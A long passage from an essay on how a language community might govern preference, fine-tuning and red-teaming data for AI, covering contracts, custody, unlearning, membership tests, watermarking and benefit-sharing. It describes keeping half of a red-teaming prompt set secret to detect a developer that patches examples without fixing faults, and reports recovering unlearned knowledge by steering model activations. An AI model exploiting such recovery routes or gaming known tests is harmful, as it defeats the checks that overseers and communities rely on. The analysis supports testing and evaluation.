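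To bind a developer, the council would have to make it sign a contract before the download. The contract could limit the comparisons to models that serve Oravi speakers, forbid passing them on, and set a date for deleting them. Breaches would be hard to detect. A model trained on stories may sometimes reproduce a line that reveals its source, but training on 5,000 choices between A and B leaves no comparable evidence. The council could trace a leaked file by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, with a few invented comparisons, but this would not reveal which models somebody had trained on it.

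If the council kept custody of the comparisons, it would train a small reward model on them itself, which should need only one good processor. The developer would send pairs of letters and receive scores, and the raters' choices would never leave the valley. However, a developer that collected enough scores could train its own copy of the reward model. Te Hiku Media's ban on building corpora addresses the same tactic.

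The council could limit the number of scores, but preference training may use hundreds of thousands of them, so a limit low enough to prevent copying might be too low for training. Custody therefore works better for testing a finished model than for training one. If the council allows training, the developer gets a model shaped by the community's judgements even though the council keeps the file, and it is uncertain whether any terms on the data also apply to the model.

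### The three levels applied to red-teaming prompts

Suppose the nurse and her colleagues have written 1,000 red-teaming prompts. A label on them would be as weak a safeguard as the notice on SAFARI's stereotypes. A contract might not stop people who mean harm, who are the main concern here, because they may sign under false names. It would still let the council check identities and keep a record of who has the file.

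Custody fits red-teaming prompts well, because a test can produce a useful result without revealing the questions. The council's testers would put the prompts to the model and report how often it failed. But if they reached a commercial model over the internet, every prompt would go to the developer's servers, where the developer could store it and train on it. With an open model, the testers could avoid this by running a copy on their own machine. A company that won't hand over its model could promise in the contract not to keep the prompts, or both sides could use an independent institute they trust.

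The developer would also need to see some of the prompts to correct the faults. The council could release 500 of them under contract and keep the other 500 secret. If the new version handled the released prompts well but still recommended river plants in answer to the secret ones, the council would know the developer had patched the examples without fixing the underlying problem. The council could repeat the test on later versions without anyone's permission, as long as the unreleased prompts had stayed secret.

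### What communities have run themselves

It would be a lot to expect a valley council to match Te Hiku Media's resources, but not every community needs them to do this. Mahelona puts the broadcaster's funding at $15 million. Vavanagi, the Hula project in Papua New Guinea, spent less than $20 on technology. A community member with technical skills but no background in web development built the platform with AI coding assistants. The translators have so far produced 12,124 sentence pairs containing 9,556 different Hula words, and the platform also accepts voice recordings.

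An administrator imports English sentences, and translators submit Hula versions. Reviewers check that each version is clear, culturally appropriate and consistent with the rest. They return weak translations with comments for improvement instead of rejecting them outright. Reviewers approved 91% of sentences at the first attempt. The administrator then exports the approved records, and the system logs who changed what.

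Olewale and colleagues propose a five-level scale of community involvement, based on who starts a project, designs it, runs it and governs the data. Level 1 is consultation only. They place Vavanagi at Level 5, where the community controls every part, and several earlier projects for other small languages between Levels 2 and 4. They scored Vavanagi themselves, but the score fits how the project began and who pays the translators.

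The Hula data is stored on Firebase, Google's cloud service. The community decides who can access the data and what can be released, but it does not physically possess the files in the way OCAP requires, and Google could change its prices or terms. Physical possession would have required buying and maintaining a server, which might have prevented the project from starting. Kukutai describes a different arrangement at Āhau, a Māori company whose app keeps family histories encrypted on users' own devices or on a computer that the kinship group controls, with no copy held by the company.

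A platform like Vavanagi could collect preference data with few changes, though its reviewers would need a different role. Reviewers can usually justify improving a clumsy translation, but changing a rater's choice between two answers would replace her opinion with theirs.

Demand for help with such projects far exceeds supply. In June 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and the GovLab, a research centre in New York, opened applications for an incubator. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* describes six months of workshops, mentoring and advice for teams that want to set up a data commons, a dataset whose community decides collectively who may use it. Applications had to be Indigenous-led and show institutional or community support, and a panel of Indigenous experts was to review them. The organisers planned to accept five or six teams,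 and The GovLab (2026) reports that 180 teams from more than 50 countries had applied by the time the call closed in August.

The incubator prepares teams to present proposals to possible funders. It will not build any datasets, so even successful teams may finish with a good plan but without a server to hold their data. The applications are evidence of how many groups want control over their data, but it is too early to judge whether the programme helps them get it.

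### Whom the restrictions keep out

When Okorie and Omino began to argue for NOODL, some advocates of openness resisted because they feared it would close off a shared resource. This is a serious worry for small languages, because their data is scarce and a developer often has to combine several collections to train anything useful. If two datasets carry different share-alike licences, nobody can merge them into a new dataset and publish it, because each licence requires the result to be released under its own terms. A large company can pay lawyers to resolve the conflict or do without the data, but a two-person start-up may give up. Even the UbuntuGuard team's safety tests depended on free access to the Amplify queries.

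NOODL's defenders reply that it places the burden on users who can afford it. A developer in Kenya can use DhoNam without paying or asking permission. Omino says the communities are willing to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". On this view, an open licence already excludes local developers in practice, because a foreign product can take their market before they finish building their own.

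This addresses the objection about exclusion well, at least where the line between users is drawn in the right place, but it addresses the objection about fragmentation less well. A few standard, mutually recognised licences would help, but NOODL's designers value variety and expect each community to set its own conditions. Marivate, who is affiliated with Lelapa AI and sympathetic to these licences, accepts that such governance takes time and trust-building, which limits how fast anyone can collect data at scale.

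Restrictions also most burden people who would have used the data responsibly anyway. A careful university will wait for Te Hiku Media's small team to answer its request, while OpenAI trained Whisper on Māori audio from the web without asking. Local developers might still be better off with licences, but one dataset under NOODL is too little evidence to tell.

The Oravi council could reduce the harm by approving some users in advance. Schools, clinics and small firms that serve the valley could get the data at once by signing a one-page agreement, wherever their offices are. The council would then have time to examine requests from large developers, which are most likely to need negotiation.

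## What control remains after a model is trained

Suppose a developer signs the Oravi council's contract, trains on the 5,000 comparisons and later sells the model to the police. The council demands its data back, and the developer deletes the file and every backup. The model still addresses aunts with the respectful pronoun, because it doesn't use the file when it generates text.

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers. Each training step slightly changes many of them, building on the changes from earlier steps. After thousands of steps, nobody can pick out the part of a number that came from one rater. Raters' choices also shape the reward model, whose scores are then used to train the language model. A developer that deletes the raters' comparisons but keeps the reward model still has most of the benefit of that data.

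### Retraining, unlearning and filtering

The surest way to remove the data's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without that data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) counts a method that uses less computation as successful only if its predictions are, on average, close to those of the retrained model. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) also calls retraining the gold standard, but says it takes too much computation to be practical for modern language models.

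The work needed to remove data depends on when it was used in training. Removing Oravi web pages from pretraining means repeating weeks or months of work. Comparisons are used near the end, so a developer that saved a copy of the model from before that stage could return to it and repeat only the later steps. A contract could require the developer to keep that copy. Repeating the later steps takes little computing for small models. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter speech recogniser for one language in an hour on 32 processors.

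Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. The simplest version, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the unwanted examples, making the model less likely to produce them. Yu and colleagues show why this can't reliably match a retrained model. They fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same procedure to make each model unlearn one of the datasets, a set of safe refusals. The results diverged within a few steps, and the damage to the models' arithmetic varied by more than 20% depending on the order.

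They also proved a version of this for a simplified linear model. When two models learn the same data in opposite orders and then undergo gradient ascent, the average squared difference between their predictions eventually grows at least as fast as (1 + ρ)^(2t), where t is the number of steps and ρ is a positive number that depends on the data and the step size. If ρ is 0.01, another hundred steps multiply this lower bound by about seven. The two models therefore can't both end up close to the same retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the remaining data, or training that developers designed with removal in mind.

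Models usually unlearned most slowly what they had learned last. This is the more worrying result for alignment data, because developers normally add preference data late. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent suppressed refusals about five times as strongly when the model had learned them first.

Language makes it even harder to remove information from a trained model. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts about 200 fictitious authors, then trained it to prefer "I don't know" to the answers it had learned about two of them. They varied the language of each step. The scores below, out of 100, show how much information about those two authors the model retained.

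| Language of unlearning | Facts learned and tested in English (93 before) | Facts learned and tested in Turkish (99 before) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 44 |
| Turkish | 77 | 4 |
| German | 76 | 70 |
| Russian | 80 | 83 |
| Chinese | 86 | 82 |

The changes have margins of error of up to 13 points, but the pattern is clear enough. If an Oravi storyteller wants details of her family removed from a trained model, the developer has to remove them in Oravi and needs someone who can write the questions in that language.

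Researchers disagree about how far forgetting spreads across languages. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that it stays mostly in the language where developers apply it, while *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that it often carries over in part. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that it can weaken substantially across languages and scripts. Unlearning in one language can also damage what the model knows in others. In one test in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), after unlearning in Arabic, the model scored 0.596 in Arabic on knowledge it was supposed to keep, but averaged only 0.030 in the other languages. Unlearning at one community's request could therefore badly damage the model for another.

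Material that a model has been made to forget may still be recoverable. Xiang and colleagues recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in one model and 90% in another, without retraining, by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the models' internal activity. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recovering private information from the raw scores a model gives to possible next words.

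An output filter leaves the model unchanged but checks each answer and blocks, for example, any that name a particular storyteller. That may be enough on a hosted service, where users have no direct access to the model, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

Most of these studies try to remove facts or a visible habit such as refusing. Researchers can check for either by asking the model questions, but they can't find out this way whether rater 17's choice between two letters still has an effect. If unlearning worked perfectly on the comparisons, the model would go back to the wrong pronoun and Oravi speakers would get worse letters. Removal makes sense for private material or after a serious breach, but a routine right to remove preference data may harm the community more than the developer.

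### What a speaker can revoke

In *The African Languages Lab*, Issaka, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a project that collects translations through an app called All Voices. They promise contributors "full revocability rights" in the same consent that covers making datasets, training models and open-source distribution.

Before training, the promise is easy to keep unless other people have made translations from the withdrawn sentence. This can happen because the app can offer a translation, once other users have approved it, as source text for translation into further languages. The Lab then has to decide whether to remove those translations too.

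After training, the contributor can stop the Lab from using her sentence again, but the sentence still affects the existing model. The Lab could remove that effect more easily than most developers because its model has only about a billion parameters and was trained in a single pass over the data. It could collect withdrawal requests and retrain without those sentences, perhaps once a year, but its ethics statement doesn't commit it to doing so.

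Once data has been openly released, a contributor can revoke very little. The Lab can take down its own copy and ask others to do the same. It restricts some data under agreements with communities and vets researchers who want access, so it knows whom to ask to remove their copies of that data.

In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) released 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages under a CC BY licence, on several sites and in a permanent archive. A separate ethical statement rules out voice cloning, but the licence allows any use with credit, so the statement is mainly a request. The archive is meant to preserve the recordings, including any that a speaker might later want to withdraw. The team acknowledges that standard licences are inadequate for such data.

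An honest consent form would state that the project will delete a contributor's data from its own files by a given date and leave it out of the next model, but can't recall copies. Fewer people might sign, but those who did would know what they had agreed to.

### Following one dataset down the chain

Suppose the council licenses 2,000 fine-tuning letters to Alder, an invented company. The contract allows Alder to use the letters only for a service for Oravi speakers. Alder instead fine-tunes a general model on them, then sells 100,000 Oravi letters generated by that model. Birch, another invented company, buys the generated letters and trains its own model on them.

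Alder has clearly broken its contract. Copyright would give the council less certainty, because courts disagree about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them, while the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy. Both were first-instance rulings.

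Proving the breach is harder. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary need not list a dataset as small as 2,000 letters. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much data in each language it trains on.

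The council could try a membership test, which checks whether a model predicts a text unusually well, a sign that it may have been trained on it. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared texts from before and after a given point in training, so that the two groups differed only in whether the model had been trained on them. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six tests beat guessing by a significant margin. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen texts, the tests correctly flagged between 0.6% and 2.5% of the training texts. Some earlier tests had looked much better because the training texts and unseen texts came from different years, a difference that a simple word count can detect without using the model.

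A stronger test trains many comparison models first. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) got this test to work in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, but in practical settings it ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These results concern pretraining. Letters used for fine-tuning are probably easier to detect, because the model sees them late and perhaps several times. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that rigorous evidence about a single item can't be obtained, and tests whole sets instead. The nurse could therefore hardly prove anything about her one prompt, though the council might prove something about 2,000 letters.

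Marking data before release improves the odds of later detecting whether a model was trained on it. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) shows that random ten-character strings and passages about invented facts both get past the filters developers use to remove duplicates. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that hidden markers still distinguish documents used in training from those that weren't more than 86% of the time after complete paraphrasing, though it derives its detection strengths from earlier studies.

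An owner can also watermark the text by having a model rewrite it to slightly favour certain words according to a secret key. A model trained on this text picks up a weaker form of the same preference. The owner then calculates how likely a preference that strong would be in a model that had never seen the data, as *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) describes. If the owner accuses developers only when this probability is below 1%, about one in a hundred innocent developers will be wrongly accused. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detected such watermarks in fine-tuned models from their answers alone, and watermarking about half the data was enough.

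The method needs a model that can rewrite Oravi well, which the valley lacks. It also works poorly when outputs are short or predictable, and a choice between A and B has no wording to mark.

Alder is still liable for the 100,000 generated letters if the contract covers the model's output, as a ban on building corpora would. Birch signed no contract, and copyright would apply to a generated letter only if it repeated a substantial part of an original. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests of whether a text or a second model derives from a given model. Running them requires the first model's training data, along with a lot of text or a set of retrained models. Alder could run these tests against Birch, but the council couldn't.

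Once Birch has trained its model, the council has almost no control left. A membership test would only check whether Birch trained on the council's letters, which it didn't. If the council planted random strings in its letters, they would be unlikely to appear in the ordinary letters Alder's model writes, and so unlikely to reach Birch. An invented fact, such as a nonexistent river festival, might reach Birch, but then the council would be teaching falsehoods about Oravi life to models that Oravi children may use. A better plan is a contract that makes Alder responsible for what others make from its model's output and requires it to impose the same terms on buyers.

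### Designs that keep removal possible

Because a community's contribution is so hard to remove after training, it helps to keep it out of the main model by using an adapter. The developer freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small set of added weights that adjust what passes through each layer. Keren and colleagues describe an earlier Meta system with a separate adapter for each language. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly. If one rater withdraws, the council retrains only the adapter.

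Adapters may not learn enough, though. Issaka and colleagues tried a common kind and switched to training the whole model because the gains were insufficient. In tests by Marivate and colleagues, a speech model with adapters got 32% of words wrong, compared with 15% and 17% for two models trained in full, although the models also differed in other ways. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so each new version needs another. The council can detach an adapter only if the council runs it. Once a developer has a copy, the council has to trust the developer to detach it.

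For some tasks, a community could own the whole model. Keren and colleagues' multilingual speech recogniser, which has 300 million parameters, got 19.2% of characters wrong in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. Fine-tuning on under eight hours of Dhivehi speech cut that to 5.5%. A chatbot needs far more than this, but a speech recogniser of that size can run on modest equipment.

With retrieval, the material stays in a store that the community controls, and the model reads a few relevant items each time it answers. Meta's system can work this way, using a few recordings and their transcripts as examples. Using examples close in meaning to the new recording led to up to 11% fewer errors than using random ones. If the council deletes a letter, the next answer can't draw on it. But whoever runs the model could copy every item it reads, so the contract has to forbid keeping copies. Retrieval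 suits letters and written rules better than thousands of bare choices.

The council could also host the whole model, not just the reward model, which would let it refuse users or switch the service off. But it couldn't take back answers the model had already given, and a customer who collected enough of them could use them to train another model.

### When a model can write the text itself

Adjovi and colleagues did something similar with commercial models, for the benefit of language communities. They tested how much usable text they could get from two models in Hausa and in Fongbe, which about two million people speak in Benin. For each language, they wrote 150 prompts in English asking for texts such as folktales, recipes, clinic conversations and vocabulary lists. They sent each prompt once to GPT-4o Mini and once to Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 600 requests.

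GPT-4o Mini produced about 155 usable words per request in Hausa and 57 in Fongbe, while Gemini produced 25 in Hausa and 1.4 in Fongbe. GPT-4o Mini's usable text, 23,192 words of Hausa and 8,574 of Fongbe, cost less than ten cents.

An answer counted as "usable" if it was long enough and a program recognised the language. The program recognised all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa but only 53% of its Fongbe, which often had French or English sentences mixed in. No native speaker checked the text, and the team didn't test whether training on it improves anything. Fongbe marks tone with accents, and the syllable *ko* can mean "harvest", "build" or "neck" depending on the tone. Nearly all of GPT-4o Mini's Fongbe answers contained accents, but nobody counted how many were right. A model asked for a traditional folktale may also invent one that isn't told in Benin.

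Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better. Adjovi and colleagues see the method as a way to return knowledge to communities whose data helped build the models, and release the results under an open licence. But a company could use the same method to avoid asking those communities for anything.

Meta's recogniser poses a similar challenge for speech. It covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. On 32 languages kept out of its training, it got 14.4% of characters wrong when given ten examples, compared with 26.3% for the best version without examples. Even if a people refused to supply training data, one speaker with ten transcribed sentences could still get a rough transcript from the system. It may do worse on a more isolated language, because half of the 32 were languages with plenty of data, such as German, and the model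 had been trained on their relatives.

The same project measured how much speakers' recordings improve a model. Meta paid people through local organisations to record spontaneous answers to questions, aiming for ten hours in each of several hundred languages. The team then trained one model with these recordings and one without. On the languages the recordings introduced, the error rate was 22.6% with them and 47.0% without. On 13 languages that the model already had from other sources, it was 11.5% with them and 39.5% without. Millions of hours of other audio had not taught the model to handle ordinary people talking in noisy places.

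How much a developer needs a community's agreement in practice depends on the language and on what the developer wants. For plain Hausa text, it needs almost no one's agreement, and no single body could have refused anyway. For Fongbe, it can get plenty of text but needs speakers to sort good sentences from bad. For Oravi, which has a few hundred web pages, the models may produce little worth sorting. This will change as models improve, so a community that plans to trade ordinary text for better terms should probably do so soon.

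Judgements and tests will be harder to replace. A model can generate a thousand questions about fever in Oravi, but it can't supply the name of the plant that people in the valley have started giving to babies this year. It also can't reliably find gaps in its own knowledge. A council that keeps control of its secret test prompts, and of the people who can grade the answers, has something a developer can't generate cheaply.

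If the Oravi have a right to a say in how a model represents them, they keep it even if text becomes cheap to produce and a company finds a way to do without their raters. But refusing to take part won't enforce that right on its own, because the company can fill its Oravi dataset with machine-written letters. Those letters may all address an aunt like a child, and a model judging them would miss the error if it had the same gap in its knowledge of Oravi.

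## Sharing the benefits

If the Oravi decide to supply judgements after all, they have to settle what they want in return. A developer can offer money, the obvious choice, or other benefits, and these benefits reach different people at different times.

| Benefit | Who receives it | When | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for time | The people who do the work | Within days, if the project pays promptly | The developer keeps whatever the data earns later |
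| Royalties on resale | The same people, if the project can still find them | Months or years later | Nobody buys the data, or the project gives it away |
| Authorship | Contributors who want their names known | On publication | It doesn't pay the rent, and contributors may need anonymity |
| Tools and copies of the data | Anyone with the equipment to use them | Once the model works | The developer stops maintaining the tool |
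| Training and jobs | A few people, often the best educated | During the project | The jobs end with the grant |
| Community fund | In principle everyone, including people who contributed nothing | After the first income | Its managers spend it badly or quarrel over it |
| Share in decisions | Whoever sits on the board | From the start, if the developer agrees early | The board can only advise, or its members work unpaid |

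### Karya's wages and royalties

Karya, one of the organisations behind the Samiksha health questions, is the best-known attempt to pay workers both wages and royalties. It sells language data to technology companies, universities and other clients at the market rate. In 2023 TIME visited villages in Karnataka where Karya's workers were reading sentences about tuberculosis aloud in Kannada. They earned about $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, plus a 50% bonus if their recordings proved accurate. One worker, Chandrika, earned $31.30 in about six hours, about as much as she kept from a month of teaching after paying bus fares.

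When Karya resells a dataset, it divides all the revenue among the people who made it, according to the hours each worked. When TIME visited, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each. It had also paid nearly $800,000 in wages to some 30,000 people, or about $27 each. The average royalty was about as much as the average worker's total wages, but fewer than one worker in seven had received one. Karya could afford to pass on all the resale revenue partly because grants covered the salaries of its 24 full-time staff.

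Karya has grown quickly since then, and reports that it had paid $4.42 million in wages by July 2026 and has more than 200,000 registered workers. That averages at most $22 per registered worker, or under five hours' work at $5 an hour, though some may never have worked. These figures don't include a total for royalties, so the $116,000 from 2023 remains the only one available.

Royalties also depend on someone paying for the data. Nearly 48,000 people recorded Indian dialects for Project Vaani, one of Karya's largest projects, and the resulting dataset is now open-source. Karya promises that workers "earn royalties whenever it is used", but anyone can use an open dataset without paying, so there is no revenue to pass on. Open release may still have been the right choice for speakers of those dialects, who need the tools that others can now build. But they benefit only as users, and those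 who made the recordings receive no further payment.

Individual earnings vary widely around the average. Even at a good hourly rate, someone who gets six hours of work a year earns little. Karya used to cap each person's earnings at $1,500 to make room for others, and in 2023 nobody had reached the cap. One woman who worked in Telugu has since earned $2,762, so Karya has evidently raised or removed it. Karya attributes the higher earnings of its top 1% to continuous access to work and progress to better-paid tasks, not to education.

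Alignment data may offer more of the better-paid work. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) records that its clients now include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some workers evaluate chatbot answers instead of reading aloud. Meta's vendor paid its preference raters at least $28 an hour but required them to know English, which most people in these villages do not know.

### Licence fees that pay for more data

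*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes the licence for an isiXhosa dataset. Researchers can use the data for free, as can companies that have their headquarters in Africa or whose largest shareholding is African. Other companies pay a fee, and a commercial agreement requires all the proceeds to go towards producing more isiXhosa data, or data in another African language if the parties agree.

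Eight speakers recorded the first ten hours for what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate. They have no claim on later fees and would earn again only if the project hired them for another round. This arrangement benefits the language more than the eight speakers. It also assumes that isiXhosa speakers need data most, when they might have preferred schoolbooks. The published extracts from the agreement don't give any body of isiXhosa speakers a vote on this choice.

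The expected revenue is also doubtful. Rajab and colleagues project growth from 10 hours of speech to 893 within a year, assuming that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the first dataset's cost and rises by 20% a quarter. Revenue over the year would then be 3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73), or about 16% of the original cost. At the same price per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would require much cheaper recording or far more buyers than Rajab and colleagues assume. They report no actual revenue.

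NOODL, the licence on the Dholuo speech dataset, lets each provider decide what users in rich countries owe. CIPIT summarises this as "royalties or benefits". The licence comes with a "split sheet", a form that songwriters use to record who did what and what percentage each will get. Filling it in before any money arrives should prevent some arguments. But Tarkowski finds the benefit-sharing terms underdeveloped and mentions no benefit that anyone has yet received under them.

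### Authorship in place of pay

Some projects offer contributors authorship of a paper, as the Amplify pilot did. A 2020 paper on machine translation from Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, names 47 people. Authorship is valuable to a lecturer or doctor who is building a career but less valuable to a farmer, and it could be dangerous for someone who wrote prompts about sexuality in Uganda.

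*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) provides the best evidence on how often contributors go without proper credit. It reports a survey of people who work on language technology for languages with little data, which received 81 replies between June and October 2024. More than 67% of respondents said that on at least one project they had not received proper credit, such as payment for a long annotation task or a part in writing the paper. Some had been offered company merchandise for months of work. Others said that prominent researchers had taken first authorship of papers to which they had contributed little or nothing.

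The survey was small and recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists and direct emails, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The 67% figure covers every kind of credit, so it doesn't show how many people went unpaid. But the respondents were mostly researchers and practitioners who know what authorship is and whom to complain to. A villager who rates answers for a vendor is in a weaker position, and nobody seems to have counted how often villagers go uncredited.

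Ousidhoum and colleagues want companies and laboratories to pay annotators, for example under binding contracts, and to agree on authorship before work begins. They also want annotators to know from the start that they can become co-authors by doing more than labelling, for instance by analysing errors in their language or choosing and explaining examples. An Oravi rater who explained why the wrong pronoun insults an aunt could qualify, but one who only chose between A and B might not, even though the dataset needs both kinds of work.

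### Dividing $60,000

Suppose 300 Oravi speakers make a preference dataset, and a developer licenses it for $60,000. The council has decided that 60% will go to the contributors and the rest to a language fund. The contributors share $36,000, an average of $120 each, and the fund gets $24,000.

The money can be divided in several ways, which the average does not show. Say that 60 people worked for 20 hours each and 240 worked for five hours each, for a total of 2,400 hours. Dividing the $36,000 by hours worked, as Karya does, gives $15 an hour. The council could instead split it equally among all 300 people, or the project could pay $5 an hour once and promise nothing further. In the last row of the table, which combines a wage with a royalty, the project first pays $5 an hour, then recovers that $12,000 from the licence fee and divides the remaining $48,000 in the same 60:40 ratio.

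| Scheme | 20-hour contributor | 5-hour contributor | Language fund | If nobody licenses the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% divided by hours | $300 | $75 | $24,000 | Nobody gets anything |
| 60% divided equally | $120 | $120 | $24,000 | Nobody gets anything |
| One payment of $5 an hour | $100 | $25 | $0 | Contributors keep $100 or $25 |
| $5 an hour, then 60% of the rest by hours | $340 | $85 | $19,200 | Contributors keep $100 or $25 |

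An equal split favours people who worked fewer hours. Those who contributed five hours make $24 an hour, while those who contributed 20 hours make $6. This may be acceptable for a dataset that needs many different voices, but it would discourage long, careful work. A single hourly payment favours the dataset's owner, who spends $12,000 and keeps $48,000.

If no licence is ever sold, the wage is all that anyone gets. A contributor offered either $5 an hour now or $15 an hour once a licence is sold would earn more on average from the royalty only if the chance of a sale were above one in three. Even then, a person who needs medicine this week would sensibly take the wage. Sales can also fail for good reasons. Rajab and colleagues mention a team that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but could not release them because it found no licence that would benefit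 the people who had made them.

In either outcome, the combined scheme pays contributors more than a royalty alone would. The fund gives up $4,800 of its share to cover this, and somebody has to risk the first $12,000, which a developer or donor can do more easily than 300 villagers.

The fund is the only part that reaches the other 39,700 people in the valley. Divided among all 40,000 speakers, $24,000 would be 60 cents each, so the fund makes sense only if the council spends it on something they can share, such as a teacher or the server that holds the data. For Hausa, the same sum would be negligible, and there is no obvious body to receive it. Marivate suggests community-owned language data might need an endowment, revenue-sharing agreements with commercial users or money from international development institutions to outlast its first grant. Only an endowment would free the Oravi from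 finding a new buyer or donor every few years.

### Tea, genes and the Cali Fund

Countries and Indigenous peoples have sought a share of what companies earn from plants, and from knowledge about them, for longer than they have for language data. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires a company that wants genetic material from a member country to follow that country's rules on consent and to agree terms for sharing the benefits. Where Indigenous peoples or local communities hold knowledge about the material, states must take steps to ensure that the knowledge is used with their consent and that they receive a share. An annex lists possible benefits, including fees, royalties, joint research and training. The treaty does not cover language data, but its method of having the parties sign a contract before the material leaves is a familiar one.

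One such contract covers rooibos, a South African shrub that the San and Khoi used long before anyone sold it as tea. In 2019, after years of negotiation with the San Council and the National Khoi and San Council, the rooibos industry agreed to pay a levy of 1.5% of the price that farmers receive for the unprocessed plant. San and Khoi trusts share the money equally. The first payment, about 12 million rand (roughly $700,000), followed in 2022.

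The levy works partly because it applies to the whole crop, so nobody has to calculate how much of a teabag's price is due to San knowledge. The crop comes from one small region and passes through a limited number of processors. South African law also required the industry to reach an agreement. A language has no equivalent product that every user must buy, and the Oravi council has no comparable law to rely on.

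Genetics then developed a problem much like web scraping. Scientists put DNA sequences in public databases, so a company can download a sequence without obtaining the plant or the permission that goes with it. Governments responded with the Cali Fund, which began operating in February 2025. It asks companies that profit from such sequences to voluntarily contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and at least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the fund had collected $7,085 by October 2026. The money came from three companies, according to *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (EconoTimes, 2026).

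At 0.1% of revenue, $7,085 corresponds to about $7 million in sales, which a large drug company makes in an hour or two. The first payment on a single kind of tea was about a hundred times that $7,085. Sherrington and Healy (2026) report in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN’s Nature* that the drug industry's international federation lobbied to weaken the fund's terms and called for a "radical rethink" of its rationale. A voluntary fund for language data would probably fare no better, because developers could praise the principle and wait for their competitors to pay first.

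### Why a model's earnings are hard to trace

The governments behind the Cali Fund have not settled what the percentage should apply to. Before the October summit ended, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether companies should pay on total revenue or could choose to pay only on products that use the sequences. A draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, also invited views on what "direct and indirect use" means.

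The amount available to a language community can depend heavily on whether a developer's contribution is based on its total revenue or only on its revenue from that language's speakers. If a developer earns $10 billion a year, including $50,000 from Oravi speakers, a 0.1% contribution would be $10 million on total revenue and $50 on Oravi revenue. The $10 million would not be a windfall for the valley, because hundreds of other language communities could claim part of it. The $50 is so small because the valley is poor, regardless of the quality of its data.

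A developer could try to measure what each dataset adds by retraining the model without it. Suppose clinics pay $100,000 for a service that needs a model to write acceptable Oravi, and either the council's letters or a church's letters would be enough to train it. The service still works if the developer removes only one set, so each set appears to be worth nothing, even though removing both would lose the whole $100,000.

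Economists' standard answer to this is the Shapley value, which averages what a dataset adds over every order in which the developer could have combined the datasets. The council's letters add $100,000 when they come first and nothing when they come second, so their value is $50,000. The church's dataset has the same value. The rule is fair, but calculating it exactly requires a result for every combination of datasets. Two datasets have four combinations, counting the empty one, and 20 have 1,048,576. Researchers can estimate the average from a sample of combinations, but each sampled combination still requires a trained model, or an approximation that takes less computation and that the parties would have to trust.

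Earnings are also hard to trace to one language's data. The Oravi letters may improve the model's answers in a related language, and its answers in Oravi depend on reasoning it learned mostly from English. Red-teaming data is even harder to value, because a good prompt about fever helps babies reach the clinic but brings the company no revenue. A fee due when the developer receives the data is cruder than a share of earnings, but the council can check whether it has been paid.

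### Objections to payment

Some people object to any payment. If knowledge belongs to a people and its ancestors, as many Indigenous speakers hold, then paying for a funeral song turns it into merchandise and encourages people to record more of them. This objection is convincing for sacred or restricted material, which should be left out rather than bought at a higher fee. It is less convincing when a rater spends an afternoon comparing letters, because a project can pay for the rater's time without buying the language.

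Refusing to discuss money can also benefit the people who have it. Some contributors told Ousidhoum and colleagues that recruiters, from both small groups and large technology companies, had said that helping their language should be reward enough. Unlike a volunteer project that speakers run for themselves, a company can't fairly ask people to work for free on something it will sell.

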